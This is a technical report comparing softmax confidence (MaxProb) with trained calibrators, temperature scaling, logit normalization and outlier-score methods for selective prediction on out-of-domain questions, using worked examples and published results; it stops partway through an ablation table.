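# Learned Abstention versus Softmax Confidence on Out-of-Domain Questions

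## What is being compared, and how is a winner decided?

Selective prediction lets a machine learning system decline inputs it is likely to get wrong. The system gives each of its answers a confidence score, shows those that score high enough and abstains on the rest. In question answering, where a program receives a question (often with a passage of text) and returns an answer, abstaining spares the user some wrong answers but also withholds some right ones. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave this trade-off its current name, the risk–coverage trade-off. Selective prediction was already about 60 years old when researchers began to apply it to deep neural networks.

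A system that can abstain uses a confidence score to decide when to answer. Softmax confidence takes almost no extra computation because the neural network already calculates it when producing an answer. Researchers have proposed many replacements that take more computation. It is hardest to tell whether they are worth the extra computation when users ask questions unlike those in the training data, which is also when wrong answers are most frequent.

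### Softmax and MaxProb

A neural classifier finishes its work by computing one raw score, called a logit, for every possible answer. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of answer $y$. Depending on the task, the possible answers may be a fixed list of labels, the options of a multiple-choice question or, in extractive question answering, every stretch of the passage that could serve as the answer. Three candidates with logits 4, 2 and 1 get probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The system returns the first candidate, and 0.84 is its MaxProb, the probability the model assigns to its top answer. If the top logit rises from 4 to 5, MaxProb rises to 0.94, because the exponential function magnifies small differences.

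Thresholding MaxProb was well known among neural-network researchers long before anyone studied it closely, according to Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), who call it softmax response in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. It became the baseline because of Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They took trained classifiers for images, text and speech and compared the MaxProb values of the test examples each classifier got right with those of the examples it got wrong. MaxProb was a poor estimate of the probability of being right. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average MaxProb of 86% on its wrong answers and 91% on pure random noise. But MaxProb was good at ranking answers. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher MaxProb than a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time on the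 digits, 87% on a harder set of images with 100 classes, and 82% on movie reviews classified as positive or negative.

The same softmax confidence score also helps detect inputs from outside the training distribution. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a general-purpose baseline that is not trivial to surpass.

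### Coverage, risk and the curve that joins them

The decision rule is the same whatever the score. The system answers when the confidence is at or above a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answered questions that it answers wrongly:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answered}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{answered wrongly}}{\text{answered}}$$

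Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that classified 93.5% of them correctly. With one threshold on MaxProb, the system answered 96.0% of the test images and got 4.9% of those wrong. A higher threshold cut the error rate to 0.9% but reduced coverage to 78.6%. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

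A risk-coverage curve can show the highest coverage at a fixed risk that users will tolerate, or the lowest risk at a fixed coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats these as two separate problems. Question-answering studies often address the first by reporting coverage at 80% or 90% accuracy (80% accuracy on the answered questions is a risk of 20%).

The size of a gain can look different depending on whether error is compared at a fixed coverage or coverage at a fixed error. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares a language model's check on its own answers with a likelihood baseline on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test. For Qwen-7B, the check lowered the error at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%, a solid but ordinary improvement. With the same check and baseline, coverage at 10% error rose from 0.9% to 46.3%.

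To avoid picking one point on the curve, researchers usually report the area under it, the risk–coverage AUC. Lower is better. *ShiftGuard* (2026) gives the usual calculation for a finite test set, which sorts the answers from most to least confident, computes the risk after admitting the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on, and takes the mean of those risks.

### Five answers, worked through

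Suppose a system has answered five questions. In order of confidence its answers are right, right, wrong, right, wrong.

| Confidence | Outcome | Coverage if the threshold stops here | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 0.90 | right | 40% | 0 |
| 0.80 | wrong | 60% | 1/3 |
| 0.70 | right | 80% | 1/4 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 |

The AUC is the mean of the last column, (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5) / 5, or about 0.197. No score can bring it to zero, because two of the five answers are wrong and a threshold that admits everything includes them. The best possible order puts the three right answers first, which gives risks of 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5 and an AUC of 0.13. The worst order puts both wrong answers first and gives about 0.71. A random order gives 0.40 on average.

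Risk rises unevenly here, falling from 1/3 to 1/4 when the fourth answer is added, because that answer is correct. The system can therefore reach at most 80% coverage with at least 75% accuracy, and only 40% coverage with at least 80% accuracy. On test sets of thousands of questions, the steps are much smaller, though the curve may still dip.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence, not on coverage. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. Suppose five answers, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The three right and two wrong answers make six pairs. The first two right answers outrank both wrong ones, and the third outranks only the last, so five of the six pairs are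 in the proper order. The AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect.

AUC and AUROC can rank two confidence scores differently. Sorted from most to least confident, the answer orders "right, wrong, right, right, wrong" and "right, right, wrong, wrong, right" both have an AUROC of 4/6, but their AUCs are 0.297 and 0.247, where lower is better. A confident mistake raises the AUC more because an early error stays in every later average. The AUC also depends on the accuracy of the underlying model, so two AUCs are easy to compare only when the same model gave the answers. Gu and Hopkins (2023) point out this dependence for area scores in general in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*.

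Published figures also use different scales. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020), which shaped most later work on question answering, reports AUC in per cent. On its test sets MaxProb scored 20.54, and a perfect ordering of the same answers would have scored 9.64. *The Art of Abstention* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports values such as 33.8 and 514.8 for the same model on two datasets. These appear to be sums over the test examples rather than means, so they are larger on larger datasets and can't be compared directly with the 2020 figures.

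### Ranking, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

All of these scores reward one ability, that of ranking right answers above wrong ones. Two neighbouring abilities are easy to mistake for it.

Calibration concerns whether a confidence value can be read as a probability. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) uses the definition from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), under which a model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ is right. The system in the table is overconfident by this standard, since its average confidence is 0.79 but only 60% of its answers are right. Squaring every confidence value would lower the average to 0.64, much closer to the actual accuracy, without changing the order of the answers, so the AUC and the AUROC would stay the same. If the system instead gave every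 answer a confidence of 0.6, it would be perfectly calibrated on these five questions but useless for selection, because any threshold would admit all of the answers or none of them.

This is why Geifman and El-Yaniv could defend MaxProb against the complaint that softmax outputs are not real probabilities. They argue that a score used for selection only needs to rank answers coherently. Kamath and colleagues identify a limit to this defence. If a score is too high on one kind of question but not on another, the overrated answers rank above better ones, so uneven calibration damages the ranking itself.

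Out-of-domain detection is the separate task of deciding whether an input comes from a different dataset or distribution than the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated error detection and out-of-distribution detection as two related problems and tested MaxProb on both. MaxProb was better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs when they differed more from the training data. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire, it separated words in tweets from newswire words with an AUROC of 0.80, but managed only 0.61 for weblogs, whose style is closer to news.

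Models do worse on unfamiliar questions, but detecting those questions is not enough to decide when a model should abstain. Kamath and colleagues trained a model on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on five other question sets built from news articles, web snippets, trivia and other material. It got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, between 40% and 48% on four of the five unfamiliar sets, and 18% on the last, SearchQA. Its accuracy on TriviaQA was 48.4%. On a test of 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 TriviaQA questions, a system that answered every SQuAD question and refused every TriviaQA question would discard about 1,940 right answers and still give the user about 760 wrong ones.

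Kamath and colleagues trained a small model to recognise whether a question came from SQuAD and used its output as the confidence score. Its AUC was 24.23, worse than the 20.54 of plain MaxProb, and coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 48.2% to 37.9%. The detector was simple, and a better one might narrow the gap. But it could not recover correct answers to unfamiliar questions unless it also learned which of those answers to trust, which would make it a predictor of errors.

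Selective prediction is also different from detecting unanswerable questions, because it deals with questions that have an answer but that the model may get wrong. A later version of SQuAD includes questions that the accompanying passage does not answer. Kamath and colleagues tried to identify these with a threshold on MaxProb and scored 53.1%, against 48.9% for a baseline that always makes the most common choice.

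### The rivals, and what it means to beat MaxProb

The alternatives to MaxProb fall into four families.

- **Separate judges.** A calibrator is a small additional model that learns to predict whether the main model's answer is right; for language models, a learned selector (a language model fine-tuned to judge proposed answers) or a probe on internal activations does the same job.
- **Repeated or multiple runs.** Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random units switched off, an ensemble runs several networks, and both combine the outputs into a confidence score.
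- **Changed training losses.** Error regularization, which Xin and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty during training when a wrongly answered example gets higher confidence than a rightly answered one; label smoothing, which softens the training labels, also aims at less overconfident probabilities.
- **Abstention training.** The answering model itself learns to choose between giving an answer and saying "I don't know".

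The name "calibrator" is misleading, since a calibrator mainly improves the ranking. MaxProb needs only the model's output probabilities, whereas a calibrator needs labelled examples, and dropout multiplies the computing time by the number of runs.

In this report, a method beats MaxProb if it has lower risk at the same coverage on questions unlike the training data. It can't win just by answering fewer questions, or by improving only on questions similar to the training data.

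The condition on coverage matters because a model can look careful just by abstaining more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first attempts 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second attempts 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first looks safer because it gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second. But it gives right answers to fewer than 5%, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. The problem is especially serious for abstention training, because a model that has learned to say "I don't know" usually gives a single point, while a score with an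 adjustable threshold gives a whole curve of risk against coverage. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare systems at matched coverage, adjusting the rival system's threshold until it answers the same share of questions and then comparing the two risks.

One could instead penalize errors directly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that, at its stricter setting, gives 0.15 for a right answer, takes away 0.85 for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining, so answering scores better on average only when the chance of being right exceeds 85%. This produces a single number that an operator can act on, but the operator must know how large the penalty should be. Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred the risk–coverage view because meaningful penalties are hard to set in many applications.

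The comparison specifies unfamiliar questions because a method can win comfortably on data like its training set and lose the advantage elsewhere. Test designs also differ, and a method may beat MaxProb in one but not in another. Some studies use only out-of-domain questions. Kamath and colleagues use a mixed test set, half familiar and half unfamiliar, with one threshold for both. They also allow the calibrator to train on known out-of-domain data, meaning labelled examples from a domain other than the training and test domains. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) adds adversarial test sets, whose examples make models fail if they rely on superficial cues.

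An AUC is weaker evidence than a comparison at one coverage level because it averages over all levels, including ones no operator would choose. It also doesn't account for the fact that an operator has to fix the threshold beforehand, while a researcher can sweep it across a labelled test set and find the right setting afterwards. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method for guaranteeing a chosen risk needs labelled examples from the distribution the system will later face, and nobody has those out of domain. Terven and colleagues come closer to the operator's position because they fit their confidence scale on TriviaQA and apply it unchanged to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions.

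## Why does softmax confidence mislead on unfamiliar questions, and can rescaling repair it?

In 1970, the pattern recognition researcher C. K. Chow proved that if MaxProb were the true chance that each answer is right, no other score would give a lower risk at the same coverage. MaxProb can therefore mislead only where the softmax probabilities differ from the true ones, and the difference affects selection only if it changes the order of the answers.

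### How the score comes out too high

Neural classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy averaged over the training data, a loss that is small when the network gives the right answer a high probability. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) points out that this pushes the softmax output towards the true probabilities of the training distribution. Training does not directly constrain the output for any other input. Given a new kind of question, the network still computes logits, and one candidate still gets the largest share of the probability.

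The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves its output unchanged, so logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same MaxProb, 0.84, as logits of −6, −8 and −9. Because MaxProb depends on how far the top candidate leads the others, a passage in which nothing fits the question well can produce the same MaxProb as a passage with an obvious answer.

Kamath and colleagues measured this in their question answering model, a version of Google's pre-trained language model BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD. MaxProb was lower on average for out-of-domain questions than for SQuAD questions, as it should be, but the drop was too small. Among answers with a MaxProb of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time out of domain, so the score was about 20 points too low for SQuAD questions and 15 points too high for out-of-domain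 ones.

Part of that gap arises because SQuAD gives the model one right answer per question during training but accepts several at test time, which makes the model look underconfident. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer at test time, MaxProb matched the accuracy on SQuAD well but was still overconfident on unfamiliar questions.

### Why the damage appears only in a mixture

An invented test of 200 questions makes the mechanism easy to see. Suppose that every question in a group gets roughly the same MaxProb.

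| Invented group | Questions | MaxProb | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 100 | 0.6 | 80 |
| Out-of-domain | 100 | 0.7 | 55 |

A system that answers the half of the questions with the highest MaxProb answers all the out-of-domain questions and gets 45 of them wrong, a risk of 45%. Answering the half with the lowest MaxProb instead selects the in-domain questions and gives a risk of 20%. Answering all 200 questions gives a risk of 32.5%, so abstaining by MaxProb is worse here than never abstaining.

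Now suppose the scores vary a little inside each group, and we subtract 0.2 from every out-of-domain score. The in-domain questions then come first, and the risk at half coverage drops to 20%. The subtraction changes how the two groups rank against each other but keeps the order inside each group the same. It would therefore change neither the AUC nor the AUROC on a test made only of in-domain questions or only of out-of-domain questions.

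The subtraction is easy in the example because each question is labeled with its domain, but a deployed system doesn't get those labels. Rescaling all the scores by one rule that keeps their order, such as squaring them, doesn't help either, because the risk at half coverage stays at 45%.

Kamath and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the share of SQuAD questions in the test set from none to all. Their trained calibrator had almost no advantage over MaxProb at either end and a clear advantage in between. This is good evidence that mixing domains causes the extra loss. It is weaker evidence that MaxProb ranks answers well within a single unfamiliar domain, because the calibrator used only a few simple features and might have missed the same errors as MaxProb.

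On test sets that were half SQuAD and half unfamiliar questions, with the MaxProb threshold set for 80% accuracy, 62% of the questions the model answered came from SQuAD and 38% from the unfamiliar set. The model was right on 92% of the SQuAD questions it answered but only 58% of the unfamiliar ones, so the unfamiliar questions accounted for more than three quarters of the wrong answers. Raising the threshold to reach 90% accuracy narrowed the gap to 97% against 71%.

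At the 48.2% coverage that MaxProb reached, the shares above imply that the system refused about 1,620 of the 4,000 SQuAD questions, and that the model would have got about 64% of those right. The system answered about 1,480 unfamiliar questions and got 58% right. On average, then, the model would have been more accurate on the SQuAD questions it refused than it was on the unfamiliar questions it answered. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from averages over 20 pairings of datasets, but they show the same pattern as the invented example.

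### Temperature scaling can reorder the answers

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* proposed to correct miscalibration. It divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. The developer picks $T$ on a labelled held-out set without changing the network.

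Xin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that temperature scaling raises or lowers the confidence on all examples and leaves their ranking unchanged. If that were always so, it could do nothing for selective prediction. It is true when there are two possible answers. Write $z_1$ for the top logit and $z_2, z_3, \dots$ for the others. Then

$$\text{MaxProb} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ge 2} e^{-(z_1 - z_j)/T}}$$

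With two answers, the sum has a single term, so at any temperature MaxProb rises with the gap $z_1 - z_2$ and the example with the wider gap ranks higher. With three or more answers, each rival adds a term, and the temperature changes how much close rivals count relative to distant ones.

| Logits | MaxProb at $T = 1$ | MaxProb at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 0.965 |
| (3, 1.5, −10) | 0.818 | 0.953 |

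In the first example, two competing logits are each 2 below the top logit. In the second, one is only 1.5 below and the other is so far below that its probability is negligible. At a temperature of 1, the two competing logits in the first example together take more probability than the single close one in the second, so the second example has higher softmax confidence. At 0.5, the single close one takes more than the two combined, and the order reverses. The two confidences are equal at a temperature of about 0.72.

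So the claim holds for two of Xin and colleagues' three main datasets, which have two labels each, but can fail on the third, which has three. Extractive question answering is much further from the two-answer case, because every stretch of consecutive words in the passage is a candidate answer, and a 200-word passage contains 20,100 of them.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, show that the reordering can be large in practice. They took 84 image classifiers that other people had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tried many ways of computing a confidence score from the logits alone. To compare classifiers of different accuracy, they rescaled the risk–coverage AUC so that a perfect ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1:

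$$\text{normalized AUC} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{best possible AUC}}{\text{risk at full coverage} - \text{best possible AUC}}$$

The five-answer example with an AUC of 0.197 would score 0.25 on this scale, since its best possible AUC is 0.13 and its risk at full coverage is 0.40.

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate classifier, plain MaxProb had an AUC of 0.440. Choosing a temperature in the usual way, to make the probabilities fit the held-out labels, lowered this to 0.351, and choosing one to minimize the AUC itself lowered it to 0.196. All three numbers would be the same if the ranking never changed. For VGG16, an older and less accurate network, they were nearly the same, at 0.184, 0.185 and 0.184.

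Ranking familiar images better is not enough to fix the mixed-domain problem. The same temperature applies to every question, so it can rank unfamiliar questions lower relative to familiar ones only if the unfamiliar questions' logits have a different shape, such as more candidates scoring close to the top one. More generally, any score that depends only on the logits gives two questions with identical logits the same confidence, even if the model is right 80% of the time on one kind of question and 45% of the time on the other.

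### Normalizing the logits

The method that did best for Cattelan and Silva drops the softmax altogether. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ from the logits, divides the result by its overall size, and uses the largest remaining value as the confidence:

$$c = \max_k \frac{z_k - \mu}{\lVert z - \mu \rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert x \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_j |x_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

A larger exponent $p$ gives the largest logits more weight in the measure of size. The developer chooses $p$ by trying small whole numbers on labelled held-out data. Dividing by the size removes the scale of the logits from the score. For example, doubling the logits from (2, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0) raises MaxProb from 0.787 to 0.965 but does not change the normalized score.

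Cattelan and Silva tuned the exponent $p$ on 5,000 images and tested on 45,000 others, repeating this over ten random splits. The best method gave a non-negligible gain over MaxProb for 58 of the 84 classifiers. The largest gain was for EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose normalized AUC fell from 0.440 to 0.169. With MaxProb, this classifier's error rate never fell below 5% at any coverage. After tuning, it reached 2% error while answering 55.3% of the inputs. The average gain across the classifiers was 0.015 with $p$ fixed at 2 and 0.069 with $p$ tuned for each one. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to tune $p$.

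For the other 26 classifiers, MaxProb was already as good as anything else tried, and normalizing could make results worse, as it did for VGG16, which went from 0.184 to 0.202. The paper therefore recommends checking on the held-out data and going back to MaxProb when normalizing brings no gain.

They also tested the method on altered images, without retuning it. ImageNetV2 is a fresh sample of photographs collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to the original photographs at five levels of severity. A ResNet-50, a common mid-sized image network, correctly classified 80.8% of the original test images, 69.8% of ImageNetV2 and 58.9% of the ImageNet-C images at the second severity level. The table gives the coverage at which accuracy can return to 80.8% with each score.

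| Test images | MaxProb | MaxProb with tuned temperature | Normalized logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 76.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-C, level 2 | 52.3% | 55.9% | 58.6% |

The gain persists under a shift, which is encouraging for a method with one setting, tuned on familiar data. But each of these test sets contains only altered images, so it measures the ranking within one unfamiliar domain, where the question answering model's overconfidence did no harm. The table's results also apply only when the threshold is set with labels from the altered images.

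Normalization may also help less on a mixture because it seems to correct underconfidence rather than overconfidence. Cattelan and Silva had expected it to cure overconfidence, but their experiments ruled that out. The classifiers that improved were underconfident, and their softmax gave too much probability to implausible classes. Cattelan and Silva suspected that training with softened labels was the cause. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested this by training image networks from scratch and varying only the amount of label smoothing. Normalization greatly improved the smoothed networks and hardly changed those trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

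Their explanation is that label smoothing holds down the top logit more when the answer is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. Among answers with the same MaxProb, the wrong ones then tend to have the higher top logit, and normalizing lowers their confidence. A network trained with plain cross-entropy shows no such difference, so the size of its logits adds no information beyond MaxProb. BERT models for question answering are normally trained with plain cross-entropy, so normalizing their logits should gain little if the explanation carries over to them.

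Xia and colleagues also ran a mixed test, the closest image counterpart to the question answering experiments. They combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence. The network trained with cross-entropy was wrong on 1.2% of the accepted photographs and 6.4% of the accepted sketches. With a common amount of label smoothing (0.1), the errors rose to 2.3% and 17.8%, and the number of accepted sketches rose from 1,148 to 1,666. Even the better network was about five times as likely to be wrong on an accepted sketch as on an accepted photograph. Kamath and colleagues found the same unevenness with text.

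### Adding an outlier score

If the logits don't carry enough information about the domain, an outlier score can supply it by measuring how much an input differs from the training data. Used alone, outlier scores are poor at selecting which inputs to answer. The outlier detector that Kamath and colleagues trained did worse than MaxProb, and Xia and Bouganis found something similar with images.

They trained networks on 200 ImageNet classes and then mixed in images from nine other sources, including random noise, medical images and photographs of similar classes. None of these images belonged to the 200 classes, so any answer to them was wrong. The system had to reject both unfamiliar images and familiar images that it would misclassify. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50, first for separating right answers from wrong ones on familiar images, and then for separating right answers on familiar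 images from unfamiliar images.

| Score | Right against wrong, familiar images | Right against unfamiliar, mean of nine sets |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.923 |
| GradNorm | 0.602 | 0.852 |
| MaxProb with an outlier score (SIRC) | about 0.90 | 0.926 |

Energy is a smooth version of the largest logit, while ViM and GradNorm also use the network's internal activations. Energy and ViM gain a little on unfamiliar images but lose much more on familiar ones. They look better at spotting unfamiliar images partly because they give misclassified familiar images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones, which hurts selective prediction.

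The last row is the authors' own method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC). It starts from a confidence score $S_1$, here MaxProb, and adds an outlier score $S_2$ that is lower for unfamiliar inputs:

$$C = -(1 - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

The first factor is the distance of MaxProb from 1. The second is a penalty that stays close to 1 while $S_2$ is normal and grows quickly once $S_2$ is unusually low. Both $a$ and $b$ are set using only familiar data, with $a$ three standard deviations below the average of $S_2$ and $b$ equal to one divided by the standard deviation.

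In the invented mixture of 200 questions, an in-domain question with a MaxProb of 0.6 and an average outlier score $S_2$ would have a penalty of 1.05 and a combined score of −0.42. An out-of-domain question with a MaxProb of 0.7 and an $S_2$ three standard deviations below average would have a penalty of 2 and a combined score of −0.60. It would then rank below the in-domain question, and the risk at half coverage would drop from 45% to 20%. But if its $S_2$ were only one standard deviation below average, its combined score would be −0.34 and it would still rank above the in-domain question. The order reverses when $S_2$ is about 2.1 standard deviations below average, so the formula helps in this example only if the out-of-domain questions have outlier scores lower than that.

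Simpler ways of combining the two scores work worse than SIRC. Adding them, as ViM does, fixes their relative weights, so improving results on unfamiliar inputs makes the ranking of familiar ones less accurate. Multiplying them, as GradNorm does, makes the result depend on the arbitrary zero point of $S_2$. SIRC also works better when the outlier score is bad. On colonoscopy images, one of the two outlier scores used was worse than random, and at a threshold that kept 95% of the right answers, ViM let through about 30 percentage points more of these images than Energy did. A version of SIRC with the same outlier score did less than one point worse than its own softmax baseline.

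SIRC's gains are uneven, though. With the outlier score in the table, it raised the AUROC on random noise from 0.893 to 0.982. On photographs of classes similar to those in training but absent from it, SIRC scored 0.855 and MaxProb 0.856. New English questions about English passages are probably more like these similar classes than like noise.

### How much of this carries over to text

Both repairs come from image classification, and neither Cattelan and Silva nor Xia and Bouganis tested question answering. Xia and colleagues include a small text experiment, but it uses film reviews, not questions.

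The closest evidence from text comes from Xin and colleagues, who replaced MaxProb with the gap between the two highest probabilities as a confidence score and got very similar results. They tested it on language tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Only one of their three main datasets could show a difference, because the other two have only two labels, and with two labels the gap and MaxProb always give the same ranking. The results give no sign that pre-trained language models have the kind of broken ranking that Cattelan and Silva repaired in image classifiers, but they cover only a few models on familiar data.

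Normalization also fails on questions with two possible answers, such as yes/no questions. Subtracting the mean leaves two numbers of equal size and opposite sign, and dividing by their overall size then gives every question the same confidence, so no threshold can separate the questions to answer from those to skip. Questions with four options don't have this problem, and extractive question answering, with its thousands of candidates, is closer to the ImageNet case.

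SIRC requires access to the network's internal activations, but the harder problem is its assumption that unfamiliar inputs are errors. This was true in the image experiments, so a larger penalty was always better. The SQuAD model, however, answered a good share of the unfamiliar questions correctly, and that share differed between datasets. The right penalty depends on this share. A penalty that is too small leaves overconfident answers in place, and one that is too large rejects correct answers, as the pure outlier detector did. SIRC sets its penalty from familiar data, which doesn't show how often the model is right elsewhere. Setting it properly for question answering would take at least some labelled questions from outside the training domain.

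## Does a trained calibrator win when familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed?

Kamath and colleagues supplied those labelled questions. They assumed that a developer cannot foresee what users will ask, but can collect a couple of thousand questions from a source other than the training data. They then tested whether a small model trained to predict errors on that source could also predict errors on another domain, absent from all the training data.

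### Twenty pairings of domains

The question answering model was BERT-base, trained on SQuAD for two passes. The unfamiliar questions came from five datasets in which, as in SQuAD, the answer is a stretch of the passage. NewsQA uses news articles. TriviaQA and SearchQA pair trivia and quiz-show questions with web snippets. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into a search engine. HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts, and Kamath and colleagues kept only the hard ones.

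In each experiment, Kamath and colleagues used one of the five datasets as the known domain and another as the unknown domain, giving 20 pairings. They tested on 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from the unknown domain. For the calibrator, they used 2,000 SQuAD questions that the question answering model had not trained on and 2,000 questions from the known domain. They trained it on 1,600 of each and used the remaining 400 of each to choose its settings. They repeated this over ten random splits and averaged the results over the 20 pairings.

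The calibrator was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that are each trained on a random sample of the examples and whose predictions are combined. Its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. It estimated the probability that the answer was right, and this estimate replaced MaxProb as the confidence without changing the answer.

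Unlike a rescaled MaxProb, the forest can give different confidences to two questions with identical softmax outputs if their passages differ in length. One of its trees might use a top-probability threshold of 0.6 for short passages and 0.8 for long ones.

The developer could instead add the 2,000 known out-of-domain questions to the question answering model's training data and keep MaxProb as the score. Kamath and colleagues tested this option. They also trained a calibrator on 4,000 SQuAD questions alone, which kept the amount of data the same.

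### The gain over MaxProb

| System | Risk–coverage AUC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, model also trained on the known domain | 19.61 | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 19.27 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known domain | 18.47 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Best possible order of the SQuAD model's answers | 9.64 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

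The full calibrator beat MaxProb on every measure. At 80% accuracy, it answered 56.1% of questions, compared with 48.2% for MaxProb. On a test of 8,000 questions, that is about 630 more answers, roughly 500 of them right and 125 wrong. At 90% accuracy, the calibrator answered about 670 more questions, 40% more than MaxProb.

The calibrator's gain is modest. It closed (20.54 − 18.47) / (20.54 − 9.64), or about 19%, of the gap between MaxProb and a perfect ordering. A random order would score about 40 on these test sets, because the model gets about 40% of the mixed questions wrong. MaxProb already covers 64% of the distance from random to perfect, and the calibrator covers 71%. Kamath and colleagues note that a perfect ordering may be out of reach for any score, and some of the remaining gap comes from strict grading. Averaging 30 runs with dropout reached 18.35 without a calibrator, but took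 30 times the computation.

More than half of the gain needed no out-of-domain data. The calibrator trained on SQuAD alone lowered the AUC by 1.27 points, and adding questions from the known domain lowered it by another 0.80. This counts against the idea that a calibrator must see unfamiliar questions before it can help with them, though the extra 0.80 required only 2,000 labelled questions.

Training the question answering model on those same questions helped less than training the calibrator on them. It lowered the AUC by 0.93 points, less than half the calibrator's reduction, and barely changed coverage at 90% accuracy. Kamath and colleagues varied the amount of known out-of-domain data, and the calibrator did better than the retrained model with MaxProb at every amount. They did not test a calibrator on top of a retrained model.

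### Which questions the calibrator adds

Most of the extra answers are to familiar questions. Kamath and colleagues report each domain's share of the answered questions and the model's accuracy in each domain. Multiplying these by the coverage figures gives approximate counts for a test of 8,000 questions.

| System and target accuracy | SQuAD questions answered | Accuracy on them | Unfamiliar questions answered | Accuracy on them |
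|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb, 80% | 2,380 | 92.5% | 1,480 | 58.0% |
| Calibrator, 80% | 3,030 | 89.1% | 1,450 | 59.6% |
| MaxProb, 90% | 1,140 | 97.4% | 540 | 71.2% |
| Calibrator, 90% | 1,850 | 94.4% | 500 | 72.3% |

At 80% overall accuracy, the calibrator answered about 650 more SQuAD questions than MaxProb. It answered about as many unfamiliar questions (roughly 30 fewer) and got 59.6% of them right, compared with 58.0% for MaxProb. At 90% overall accuracy, it gave slightly fewer right answers to unfamiliar questions than MaxProb did.

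The calibrator beats MaxProb on the mixture as a whole because it ranks SQuAD questions higher, which corrects part of MaxProb's misordering. At the same coverage, its risk on unfamiliar questions is barely lower than MaxProb's. The calibrator therefore directly helps an operator whose users mostly ask familiar questions, but it does little for one who worries about wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. The system still gets about four in ten of the unfamiliar questions it answers wrong.

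### Softmax probabilities and passage length

To find out which inputs mattered, Kamath and colleagues removed them and trained the calibrator again.

| Calibrator inputs | AUC | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 18.47 | 56.1% |
| Without the answer length | 18.60 | 55.7% |
| Without the highest probability | 18.61 | 55.5% |
| Without the second to fifth probabilities | 19.11 | 54.3% |
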